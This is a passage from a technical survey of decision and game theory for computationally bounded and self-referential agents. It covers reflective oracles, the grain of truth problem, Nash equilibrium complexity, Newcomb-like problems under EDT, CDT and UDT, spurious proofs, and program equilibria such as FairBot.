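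The agent must not overestimate in the long run, so the average of $e_t - r_t$ must have no positive limit. It must also "cover" every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it, which it can get only by following the hypothesis in a set $M$ of test rounds. The hypothesis's record,

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t),$$

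must fall without limit over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose round $t$ offers a choice between a payment equal to the $2^t$-th binary digit of π and a certain payment of 0.6. The hypothesis "take the 0.6 and promise 0.6" always earns what it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimate is at least 0.6. The agent must also earn at least 0.6 on average, and if the digits are unpredictable, it can do so only by taking the certain payment in nearly every round. If the certain payment is 0.4, consider the hypothesis "bet on the digit and promise 0.49". This hypothesis earns 0.5 on average when tested, so its record rises, and the agent must learn to bet on the digit. On the self-referential problem, the agent learns to take the certain 0.5.

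In general, if an option reliably gives at least a certain reward and a fast program can verify this, the agent learns to get at least that much on average. If no program with the agent's computing time can distinguish an option's rewards from random ones, the agent learns to get, on average, at least that option's average reward.

Such agents exist and can be built with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, makes the choice and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, so it can always afford another test. But over a million rounds, the allowances of all hypotheses together total only about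 24. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed this sum, so it averages at most about 0.000024 per round.

These allowances make learning slow. Suppose hypothesis 1 earns a steady 0.5, and hypothesis 1,000 would earn 0.9 if it won an auction. Hypothesis 1,000 needs about $10^{217{,}000}$ rounds to save enough to outbid hypothesis 1. Allowances of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$ also meet the conditions and reduce the wait to about 60 billion rounds, but they permit more overestimation along the way.

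The agent must also run slightly longer than the hypotheses it considers. If hypotheses may take time proportional to $g(t)$, the auction takes $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ can grow arbitrarily slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that time proportional to $g(t)$ is not enough if the agent repeatedly faces a real choice and estimates a reward of less than 1. If it were enough, some hypothesis could simulate the agent, recommend an option that the agent doesn't take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would repeatedly reject this hypothesis without ever testing it.

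Like logical induction, the theory does not help with a single bet. It requires an agent to learn to treat remote digits of π as fair coins, but not to do so from the start. Oesterheld and colleagues say that, in practice, no theory could give us the odds to accept on an arbitrary mathematical conjecture. Their agents also aim only for the current round's reward. If such an agent owned the worn machine in the earlier planning example, it would never pay for a service, because running the machine always earns more that day.

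## Best responses to other reasoning agents

A decision is harder to analyse when someone else is trying to predict it. In game theory, which studies such situations, each player is supposed to predict the others' choices and then make the best choice given that prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives their payoffs, with player 1's first.

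| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. In this game, defecting is the best response to either action. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The only equilibrium of this game is for both players to defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

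Some games have no equilibrium in which each player chooses a definite action. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and otherwise player 2 wins. Whatever the two actions are, the loser would have done better to switch. But if both players toss their coins, neither can gain by doing anything else. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

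In a game played once, finding a best response to a known strategy takes little computation. With 1,000 actions on each side, it takes a million multiplications. The problem becomes hard when the game is repeated forever, or when a program has to find strategies that are best responses to each other.

### Opponents with no computable best response

In a repeated game, a strategy maps the history so far to the next action, and it can be any program that does this. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that some of these programs have no computable best response. Their theorem covers a large class of discounted games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, proved a similar theorem for players who care about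 their long-run average payoff, with a proof that is easier to follow.

Suppose every program has a number. Let $A$ be the programs that stop and print 0 when run on their own numbers, and $B$ the programs that stop and print something else. No program can reliably tell $A$ from $B$. To see why, suppose a program $Q$ always stops, prints 1 for every member of $A$, and prints 0 for every member of $B$. If $Q$ prints 0 when run on its own number, it belongs to $A$ and should have printed 1. If it prints anything else, it belongs to $B$ and should have printed 0.

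The opponent turns this into a series of tests. In round $2^t$, the player must cooperate if program $t$ is in $A$ and defect if it is in $B$. If program $t$ never stops, either action passes. In all other rounds, both players should cooperate. The opponent simulates the programs for more steps each round and defects forever once it finds a mistake. The opponent is an ordinary program because each round requires only a finite simulation.

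Only 19 of the first million rounds are tests, so the payoffs in the test rounds don't affect the long-run average. Every test has a right answer, so a best response exists: a player that passes every test and averages 3. But passing every test would require distinguishing $A$ from $B$, which no computable player can do. Every computable player therefore eventually makes a mistake, and then averages at most 1.

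If players discount the future, a very late punishment may not outweigh what the player gained by answering wrongly. The opponent could deal with this by making both answers equally profitable in the short run. Discounting also makes the theorem less of an obstacle, as it did for infinite plans in a POMDP. A player that knows the opponent's program can simulate it against every sequence of actions up to some distant round to find a response within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best. This doesn't work when payoffs are long-run averages. Dargaj and Simonsen cite a result of Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang that in the Prisoner's Dilemma some polynomial-time strategy has no computable response that is even approximately optimal in the long run.

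Dargaj and Simonsen also determine exactly which games allow such opponents when payoffs are long-run averages. The opponent needs an action that lowers the player's maximum payoff, as defecting does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it reduces the maximum from 5 to 1. Rock-paper-scissors has no such action, because the player can beat any move it foresees. A program can foresee a computable opponent's next move by simulating the opponent, although two programs can't both do this to each other.

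### Finding an equilibrium of a finite game

NP-hardness is unsuitable for measuring how hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium, because every finite game has one. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that the search can't be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers believe. But Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that some more specific questions are NP-hard, such as whether a game has a second equilibrium, or one whose total payoff exceeds a given amount.

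Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems in which a particular argument guarantees a solution. In the basic problem, arrows join $2^n$ points, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. The input consists of two short programs, which compute the next and previous points, and a starting point that has an arrow out but none in. The path from there can't revisit a point, because that point would need a second incoming arrow, or a first if it were the starting point. So the path must end. The problem is to find its end, or the end of any other path. Following the arrows always works, but with $n = 100$ the path may have $10^{30}$ points.

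Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm in 1964 that finds equilibria of two-player games by moving from one pair of strategies to the next until it reaches a pair that are best responses to each other. The algorithm is often fast, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which every path it can take is exponentially long.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium to high accuracy is PPAD-complete for games with several players. Any path problem in PPAD can therefore be translated into a game whose equilibria give the end of a path. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the theorem to two-player games. The translation uses small groups of players to do arithmetic on their probabilities. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a simple example, a group that copies a probability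 from one player to another.

Suppose player 1 chooses action 1 with probability $x$, and a copier does so with probability $y$. The copier earns 1 for matching a third player. The third player earns 1 by playing 0 when player 1 plays 0 and the copier plays 1, and by playing 1 when player 1 plays 1 and the copier plays 0. So action 0 earns the third player $(1-x)y$ on average, and action 1 earns $x(1-y)$. If $y > x$, action 0 earns more, so the third player always chooses it and the copier matches, which makes $y = 0$. If $y < x$, action 1 earns more, so both always choose it, which makes $y = 1$. Both cases are contradictions, so $y = x$ in equilibrium.

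Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are intractable. If P = NP, they are all easy, so assuming they are hard is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Cryptographers have shown that they are hard if certain encryption tools are secure.

Approximation helps somewhat. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a pair of strategies is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium when neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding one remains PPAD-complete if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like a fixed power of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. For a constant $\varepsilon$, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a faster method in 2003. If we draw about $12 \ln n / \varepsilon^2$ actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy and play them equally often, expected payoffs hardly change. A program can therefore try every pair of lists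 of this length, which takes time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$. With 1,000 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, however, each list has about 8,300 entries, so the method is impractical. A polynomial-time algorithm from 2022 guarantees $\varepsilon = 1/3$.

Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some small constant $\varepsilon$ the quasipolynomial time is almost necessary. His proof relies on "ETH for PPAD", the assumption that the path problem takes time exponential in the length of its description, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This assumption could still be true even though ETH has been refuted, because translating the path problem into 3-SAT and running the new algorithms on it shrinks the exponent by less than a factor of $\log n$, which the assumption allows. A stricter version without the logarithmic factors would now be false.

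### Easier games and easier goals

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and equilibria are easy to find. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 3 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 2 if they differ. If player 1 shows heads with probability $p$, player 1's expected payoff is $5p - 2$ when player 2 shows heads and $1 - 3p$ when player 2 shows tails. Player 1 maximises the smaller of these by choosing $p = 3/8$, which makes both equal to $-1/8$. So the game slightly favours player 2, although it looks fair.

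With more actions, the program looks for probabilities that guarantee a payoff of at least $v$ against every opposing action, with $v$ as large as possible. This is a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time. The guarantee holds against any opponent, so player 1 doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do.

For other games, a program can aim for a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution $P$ and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. For player 1, this means that for every recommended action $a$ and every alternative $a'$,

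$$\sum_b P(a,b)\,\big[u_1(a,b) - u_1(a',b)\big] \ge 0,$$

where $u_1$ is player 1's payoff and $b$ is the action recommended to player 2. A traffic light at a crossing is an example. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, and so prefers to stop.

These conditions are linear in $P$. A two-player game with 100 actions per player gives a linear program with 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 such inequalities, which ordinary software can solve. The same program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, whereas the same problem for Nash equilibria is NP-hard. However, somebody has to supply the mediator.

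Repeated play can replace the mediator. A player's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by always taking that action against the moves the others actually made. A simple algorithm gives each of $n$ actions a weight, multiplies the weight after every round by a factor that grows with the action's payoff, and picks actions in proportion to their weights. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, its expected average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$. For 1,000 actions, this bound is below 0.01 after 35,000 rounds. If both players of a zero-sum game use such algorithms, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. In general games, if all players use algorithms that also eliminate the regret for not replacing one particular action with another whenever they played it, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

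Low regret is a weaker goal than a best response in the repeated game, because it ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. Suppose the opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma always copies the player's previous move. Cooperating forever earns 3 per round. But defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating against any move, so a player with vanishing regret must defect in almost every round, and its average payoff falls to about 1.

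### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian player would foresee the copying, provided its prior includes opponents that copy. It starts with probabilities for the other's possible strategies, updates them after every round, and plays a best response to its beliefs about the whole future. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all players do this, play in a repeated game eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their theorem needs a condition on the players' beliefs, which holds if those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

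In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) discuss a small class of strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma that meets the condition. Each strategy cooperates until some round $t$, which may be infinite, or until anybody defects, and then defects forever. A player who is almost sure that the other will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, which is another strategy in the class. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the strategies in the class, the class contains a best response.

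But such a player would understand only a very small set of opponents. The obvious way to enlarge the set is to include every computable strategy, but a best response to a mixture of them all is generally uncomputable, for much the same reason as AIXI is. A player that best-responds to such a mixture therefore gives probability zero to an opponent that reasons as it does.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that the difficulty has sources other than computability. Suppose each player in repeated Matching Pennies believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a coin every time, and gives each possibility some probability. Either player could learn to predict any of these strategies. But a player who learns that the other always shows heads should exploit this, and none of the three strategies lets a player act on what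 they have learned.

Suppose that player 1 opens with heads and player 2 with tails. From the second round on, both show tails, player 1 to match the tails it has seen and player 2 to differ from the heads it has seen, so the coins match in every round. Player 2 has now seen one head followed by tails, which only the coin-tossing strategy could produce. It concludes that player 1 is tossing a coin, in which case every action would be equally good, so it may keep showing tails and lose forever.

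Nachbar proves that larger classes have the same problem. For every deterministic strategy $s$ in Matching Pennies, the opponent has a strategy $s'$ that beats $s$ in every round. So $s$ can be a best response only for a player whose beliefs would prevent it from learning to predict $s'$. If the class is the same for both players and allows trivial changes to strategies, such as swapping heads and tails, it contains an $s'$ for every $s$ in it. Randomised strategies don't help, because if one is optimal, so is every deterministic strategy that it might follow. Adding cleverer strategies makes the best responses cleverer too, so they remain outside the class.

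The theorem covers every game without a weakly dominant action if the players are impatient enough, and it covers Matching Pennies and several other games for any degree of patience. Learning can still succeed, but Nachbar concludes that caution about the opponent isn't enough to guarantee it, and that players' beliefs must already be partly coordinated before the game starts.

Foster and Young found another obstacle, which arises when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if both actions have the same expected value. If small random amounts drawn from a continuous range are added to the payoffs, exact ties have probability zero, so both players act deterministically. If they could predict each other, the one who was about to lose would switch. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) describes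 the resulting feedback loop, in which a player's reaction to its own prediction changes the opponent's behaviour and makes the prediction wrong. Whichever learning rule the players use, the predicted probability differs substantially from the real one in a positive fraction of rounds.

### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulation contains another. An oracle for the halting problem would not solve this, because it can predict ordinary programs but not programs that use the oracle themselves. Kusum points out that the same is true of every deterministic oracle. The ideal predictor for programs with access to an oracle is never computable with that oracle, and a stronger oracle has the same problem with programs that can use it.

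Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program $M$, which prints 0 or 1 and may toss coins, and a threshold $p$. The oracle's answer $O(M,p)$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad \Pr(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

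The oracle may answer randomly when the probability equals the threshold, and this exception blocks the usual paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will print 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which puts the probability at the threshold. Fallenstein and colleagues prove with a fixed-point argument that some oracle satisfies the conditions for all questions at once.

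An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it writes a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{E[u(1)] - E[u(0)] + 1}{2},$$

where $E[u(a)]$ is the expected utility of action $a$. It asks whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes the answer as its action. If action 0 has utility 0.20 and action 1 has utility 0.15, the probability is 0.475, so the oracle answers 0. The agent never has to run the program, which may contain other agents of the same type.

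When two such agents play Matching Pennies, a reflective oracle must make each choose heads with probability 1/2. If it made player 1 choose heads 70 per cent of the time, player 2 should always choose tails, and then player 1 should never choose heads. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in any finite game, the agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. They present this result as a foundation for game theory in which players are simply part of the world.

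For every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. When a game has several equilibria, as when two drivers each choose a side of the road, the shared oracle determines which one they play. This is a drawback of the theorem, because the oracle settles in advance how the players coordinate.

### Strategies that predict themselves

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to propose a solution to the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, including all computable ones. They also proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply such a solution.

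The main step is to show that a mixture over the whole class also belongs to the class. Some programs never print a next move, so the probabilities in a plain mixture can sum to less than one. The oracle's answers distribute the missing probability among the possible moves. A program that has a copy of its own code can query the oracle to find how likely its earlier outputs were, and use this to compute its next prediction. The resulting mixture gives weight to every strategy in the class, and the class also contains a best response to it.

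Wyeth and colleagues explain why the impossibility theorems don't apply. Nachbar's theorem requires that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contain a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomised one might take. They show that this requirement fails by constructing a randomised strategy that, in round $t$, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for program $t$. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some program $t$, so in round $t$ it takes an action that the randomised strategy would never take. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that vary over all real numbers, but this class contains only countably many games. The oracle can also fill in missing probabilities so that two actions tie exactly.

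Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence in two settings. If the players know they are in a particular repeated game and use Bayesian beliefs over the class, play eventually resembles play in an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. If the players don't know the game, or even that other players exist, they may, like AIXI, never explore enough to learn. Wyeth and colleagues therefore add exploration through Thompson sampling. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response then tends to one. These strategies are limit computable.

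Limit computability is not enough for a player that has to move, because a program can't determine when its guesses have settled. The theorems also don't establish how many rounds convergence takes, or which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, patient players have equilibria in which they always cooperate and others in which they always defect.

The proofs assume that all players consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for humans. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of one mind.

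Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The agents' prior favours worlds with short descriptions. A world with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents, so an agent's own choices become evidence about what others will do. If an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3q$ and defecting $5 - 4q$, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7. These agents converge to "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent does best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about its similarity to the others. These needn't be Nash equilibria. The proof of convergence again requires the grain of truth, which the oracle supplies.

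Kusum's predictor, which can learn a pattern that covers only some of the data, also belongs to the class it predicts. Any hypothesis that a program can build by editing the predictor's own forecasts is therefore in the class, and can't do much better than the predictor. Kusum uses this for rules that only set limits on a probability, such as "the next bit is 1 with a probability of at least 0.8". If a program of $K$ bits computes the limits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

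$$\frac{(K + C)\ln 2}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the rule. For a 1,000-bit rule and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 35,000 if we ignore $C$. An opponent whose behaviour follows a partial rule fits this description, but the theorem concerns prediction alone and says nothing about how to respond.

A program could try to compute only the oracle answers it needs. Suppose $n$ programs ask questions only about one another, and each asks at most $B$ questions. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with $n(2B+1)$ players, two actions each, whose equilibria give consistent answers. The copying trick described above provides independent random answers when a program asks the same question twice. For ten programs with three questions each, the game has 70 players. But answering even a finite set of these questions is PPAD-hard, because Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou's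 hardness proof applies to games with many players and two actions each, and the equilibria of any such game can be written as answers to one oracle question per player. Two agents that compute the answers separately may also find different equilibria, and then their predictions of each other can be wrong.

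## Decision theories for Newcomb-like problems written as programs

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, simplifies mutual prediction to one chooser and one predictor. An agent faces a transparent box that holds \$1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds \$1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the agent chooses.

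Agents that take only the opaque box usually get \$1 million. But the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, and both boxes together always hold \$1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Decision theories differ on which of these facts should determine the choice.

### Three quantities to maximise

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action $a$ by the outcomes $o$ that the agent should expect on learning that it will take $a$:

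$$V_E(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o).$$

Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory among philosophers, judges an action only by its effects. It replaces $P(o \mid a)$ with $P(o \mid do(a))$, the probability of $o$ if something outside the model set the action to $a$. Setting the action this way doesn't change the probability $q$ that the opaque box is full. Taking only the opaque box then has an expected value of $1{,}000{,}000q$, and taking both has an expected value of $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, so a CDT agent takes both.

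Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It evaluates a policy $\pi$, which gives an action for every possible observation, by supposing that the agent's own program $A$ computes that policy:

$$V_U(\pi) = \sum_o P(o \,\Vert\, A = \pi)\,U(o).$$

The double bar marks a supposition about what a program outputs. Nobody has a satisfactory general definition of this kind of supposition, but the intended reading is clear enough in Newcomb's problem. The prediction depends on the same program as the choice, so the agent takes one box.

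EDT and UDT recommend different actions in a blackmail case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). An agent faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it \$150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, demands \$100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. An EDT agent therefore expects to lose \$100 million by paying and \$150 million by refusing, so it pays. Over all cases, a policy of paying loses an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars, while a policy of refusing loses 0.6 million. CDT and UDT agents both refuse.

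UDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT in Dai's main example. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$100, and on tails it pays \$10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. A policy of paying gains \$4,950 on average, so a UDT agent pays.

Many decision theorists think it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and even to defect against an exact copy of oneself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Soares and Fallenstein reply that a programmer whose program will play against its own copy would do better not to write a CDT agent.

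### What the code needs to know

To compute the causal quantity, a program needs a Bayesian network whose arrows stand for causes, with one node for the agent's action. It deletes the arrows into that node, sets the node's value, and computes the probabilities of the outcomes. This last step is ordinary inference, so it is tractable if the network's treewidth is low.

The theory doesn't supply the graph, and an accurate physical description of a robot contains transistors, none of which is labelled "the action". Soares and Fallenstein add that some decisions might take enough computation to overheat the hardware, an effect that a graph with a single decision node leaves out.

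A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code will fix its decision rule only for predictions and copies made after the rewrite. Suppose it knows that it will be copied and will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, because this causes both players to cooperate. If it can do so only after the copying, each copy treats the other's behaviour as causally independent of its own and leaves its code unchanged. Anyone who already holds the agent's original code can still exploit it after a rewrite.

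The evidential quantity requires the probability of each outcome $o$ conditional on the agent's own act $a$. If a deterministic agent knows its program well enough to be certain that it won't take $a$, then $P(a) = 0$ and $P(o \mid a)$ is zero divided by zero. Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do makes the ratio defined, but its value may still be absurd. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right is then evidence of damage, so the agent expects going right to end badly and keeps going left.

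The agent could instead try each action occasionally at random, provided it can't predict when. It would then learn what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. A rare random theft might go unpunished, but nobody would hire an applicant whose code makes it steal routinely.

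One of UDT's two computational problems is the number of policies. With 20 yes-or-no observations there are about a million situations, and with two actions in each there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ policies. This doesn't matter when the best action in each situation can be found separately. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches balls being drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones, and states the probability that the next is red. If its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour, its best policy is to state 4/9 after one red ball, the same answer Bayes' rule gives. The situations can't be treated separately if a predictor reacts in one of them to what the agent would do in another.

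The agent must also use computation to work out what would follow if its program returned something else. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. Logical induction has since provided a theory of such uncertainty, but its estimates are unreliable for options the agent is nearly sure not to take.

One could try a graph with a node for the output of the agent's program and arrows to everything that depends on it. To draw the arrows, the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when it is written in another language or disguised. No program can do this in every case, because it is undecidable whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output. Even a complete list of copies would leave out an opponent that imitates the agent 80 per cent of the time, or one that relies on a rough model of it.

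### An agent that searches for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a method that needs no graph. The agent has the text of its own program $A$ and of a program $E$ that computes the outcome and contains $A$ somewhere inside. (A standard trick lets a program refer to its own text.) It then works through the outcomes from best to worst:

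1. For each action $a$ in turn, check whether the axioms of arithmetic prove "if $A$ returns $a$, then $E$ returns this outcome".
2. If they do, return $a$ and stop.
3. If no action qualifies, move to the next best outcome. If none is left, return a default action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent first looks for a proof that cooperating yields 5, then for a proof that defecting yields 5. Neither exists, so it looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3. The two players run the same program, so if one cooperates, both do, and the agent can therefore prove in arithmetic that cooperating yields 3. It then cooperates. The agent never had to locate its copy, because the proof itself shows that both players act alike.

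This agent isn't misled because it returns $a$ whenever it finds a proof of "if $A$ returns $a$, then $E$ returns $o$". Returning $a$ makes the condition true, so if arithmetic proves only truths, the agent gets $o$. For example, it can't find a proof that defecting yields 5, because it would then defect, its copy would too, and it would get 1.

Running the method exactly requires an oracle for the halting problem, because the agent may move on from an outcome only if no proof of any length exists. The method also requires certainty about outcomes, so it doesn't cover a world with random events. Being able to predict people can also lower the agent's payoff. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each is paid the number they wrote if the two numbers add up to at most 10. A human who knows that the agent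 can predict people writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

The method also fails when used to judge other programs. Consider a program that always answers "low", in a world where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Arithmetic proves that this program never answers "medium". Because "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, arithmetic also proves that if the program answers "medium", it gets 3. If the search checks "medium" before "high", it names "medium" as the program's best option.

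### The five-and-ten problem

A slightly different search can make an agent choose the smaller of two sums. Suppose the agent can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one with $x > y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent takes the 5 if the search is long enough.

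The argument uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If arithmetic proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then it proves $P$ itself. Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". Suppose $P$ is provable. Then the agent will find a proof and take the 5. The first half of $P$ is true because the bill is worth 5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves $P$, and the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

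Researchers call this a spurious proof, although it is logically valid. The agent's mistake is to read "if I take the 10, I get 0" as information about what the 10 is worth. Checking proofs more carefully doesn't help. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside only after verifying it, but a malicious supplier can still mislead the agent with a valid proof.

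The agent that goes through outcomes from best to worst takes the 10, because it first looks for an action that yields 10 and quickly proves that taking the 10 does. It never rejects an action because of a proof that the action is bad, so a bad forecast can't be self-fulfilling. But an agent in an uncertain world usually has to compare estimates for all its options, which makes self-fulfilling bad forecasts possible again. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent only 95 per cent sure of facing this problem can make the same mistake within that 95 per cent. Preferring short proofs doesn't prevent this, because the spurious proof may be the shortest in a world that is hard to predict.

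### Problems where only the action counts

A decision procedure is hardly at fault for losing to a predictor that punishes it for how its code is written, so a natural restriction is to fair problems, in which the reward depends only on what the agent does. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that for each provably fair problem, there is a true statement that makes the proof-searching agent choose optimally when added to the axioms of arithmetic. The post also proves that the agent does at least as well as any rival of the same logical type if the agent's axioms can prove what the rival chooses and receives.

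The axioms have to vary with the problem, because no single procedure is best on all fair problems. For any procedure $D$, we can write a problem that first computes what $D$ would choose on this same problem. It then gives a reward of 1 to an agent that makes that choice and 2 to an agent that makes any other. The problem is fair because the reward depends only on the action. $D$ gets 1, while a program that always makes one of the other choices gets 2. The hostile environment that defeats every computable version of AIXI works on the same principle.

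### Programs that read each other

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. Suppose two programmers each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each program can read the other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither programmer would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the program "cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to mine, and otherwise defect" form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. But if one programmer adds a comment to their copy, both programs defect.

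*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. Arithmetic can prove from their code that if their mutual cooperation is provable, they cooperate. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves that they cooperate, and each FairBot finds the proof. The argument still works if the two programs are written in different programming languages.

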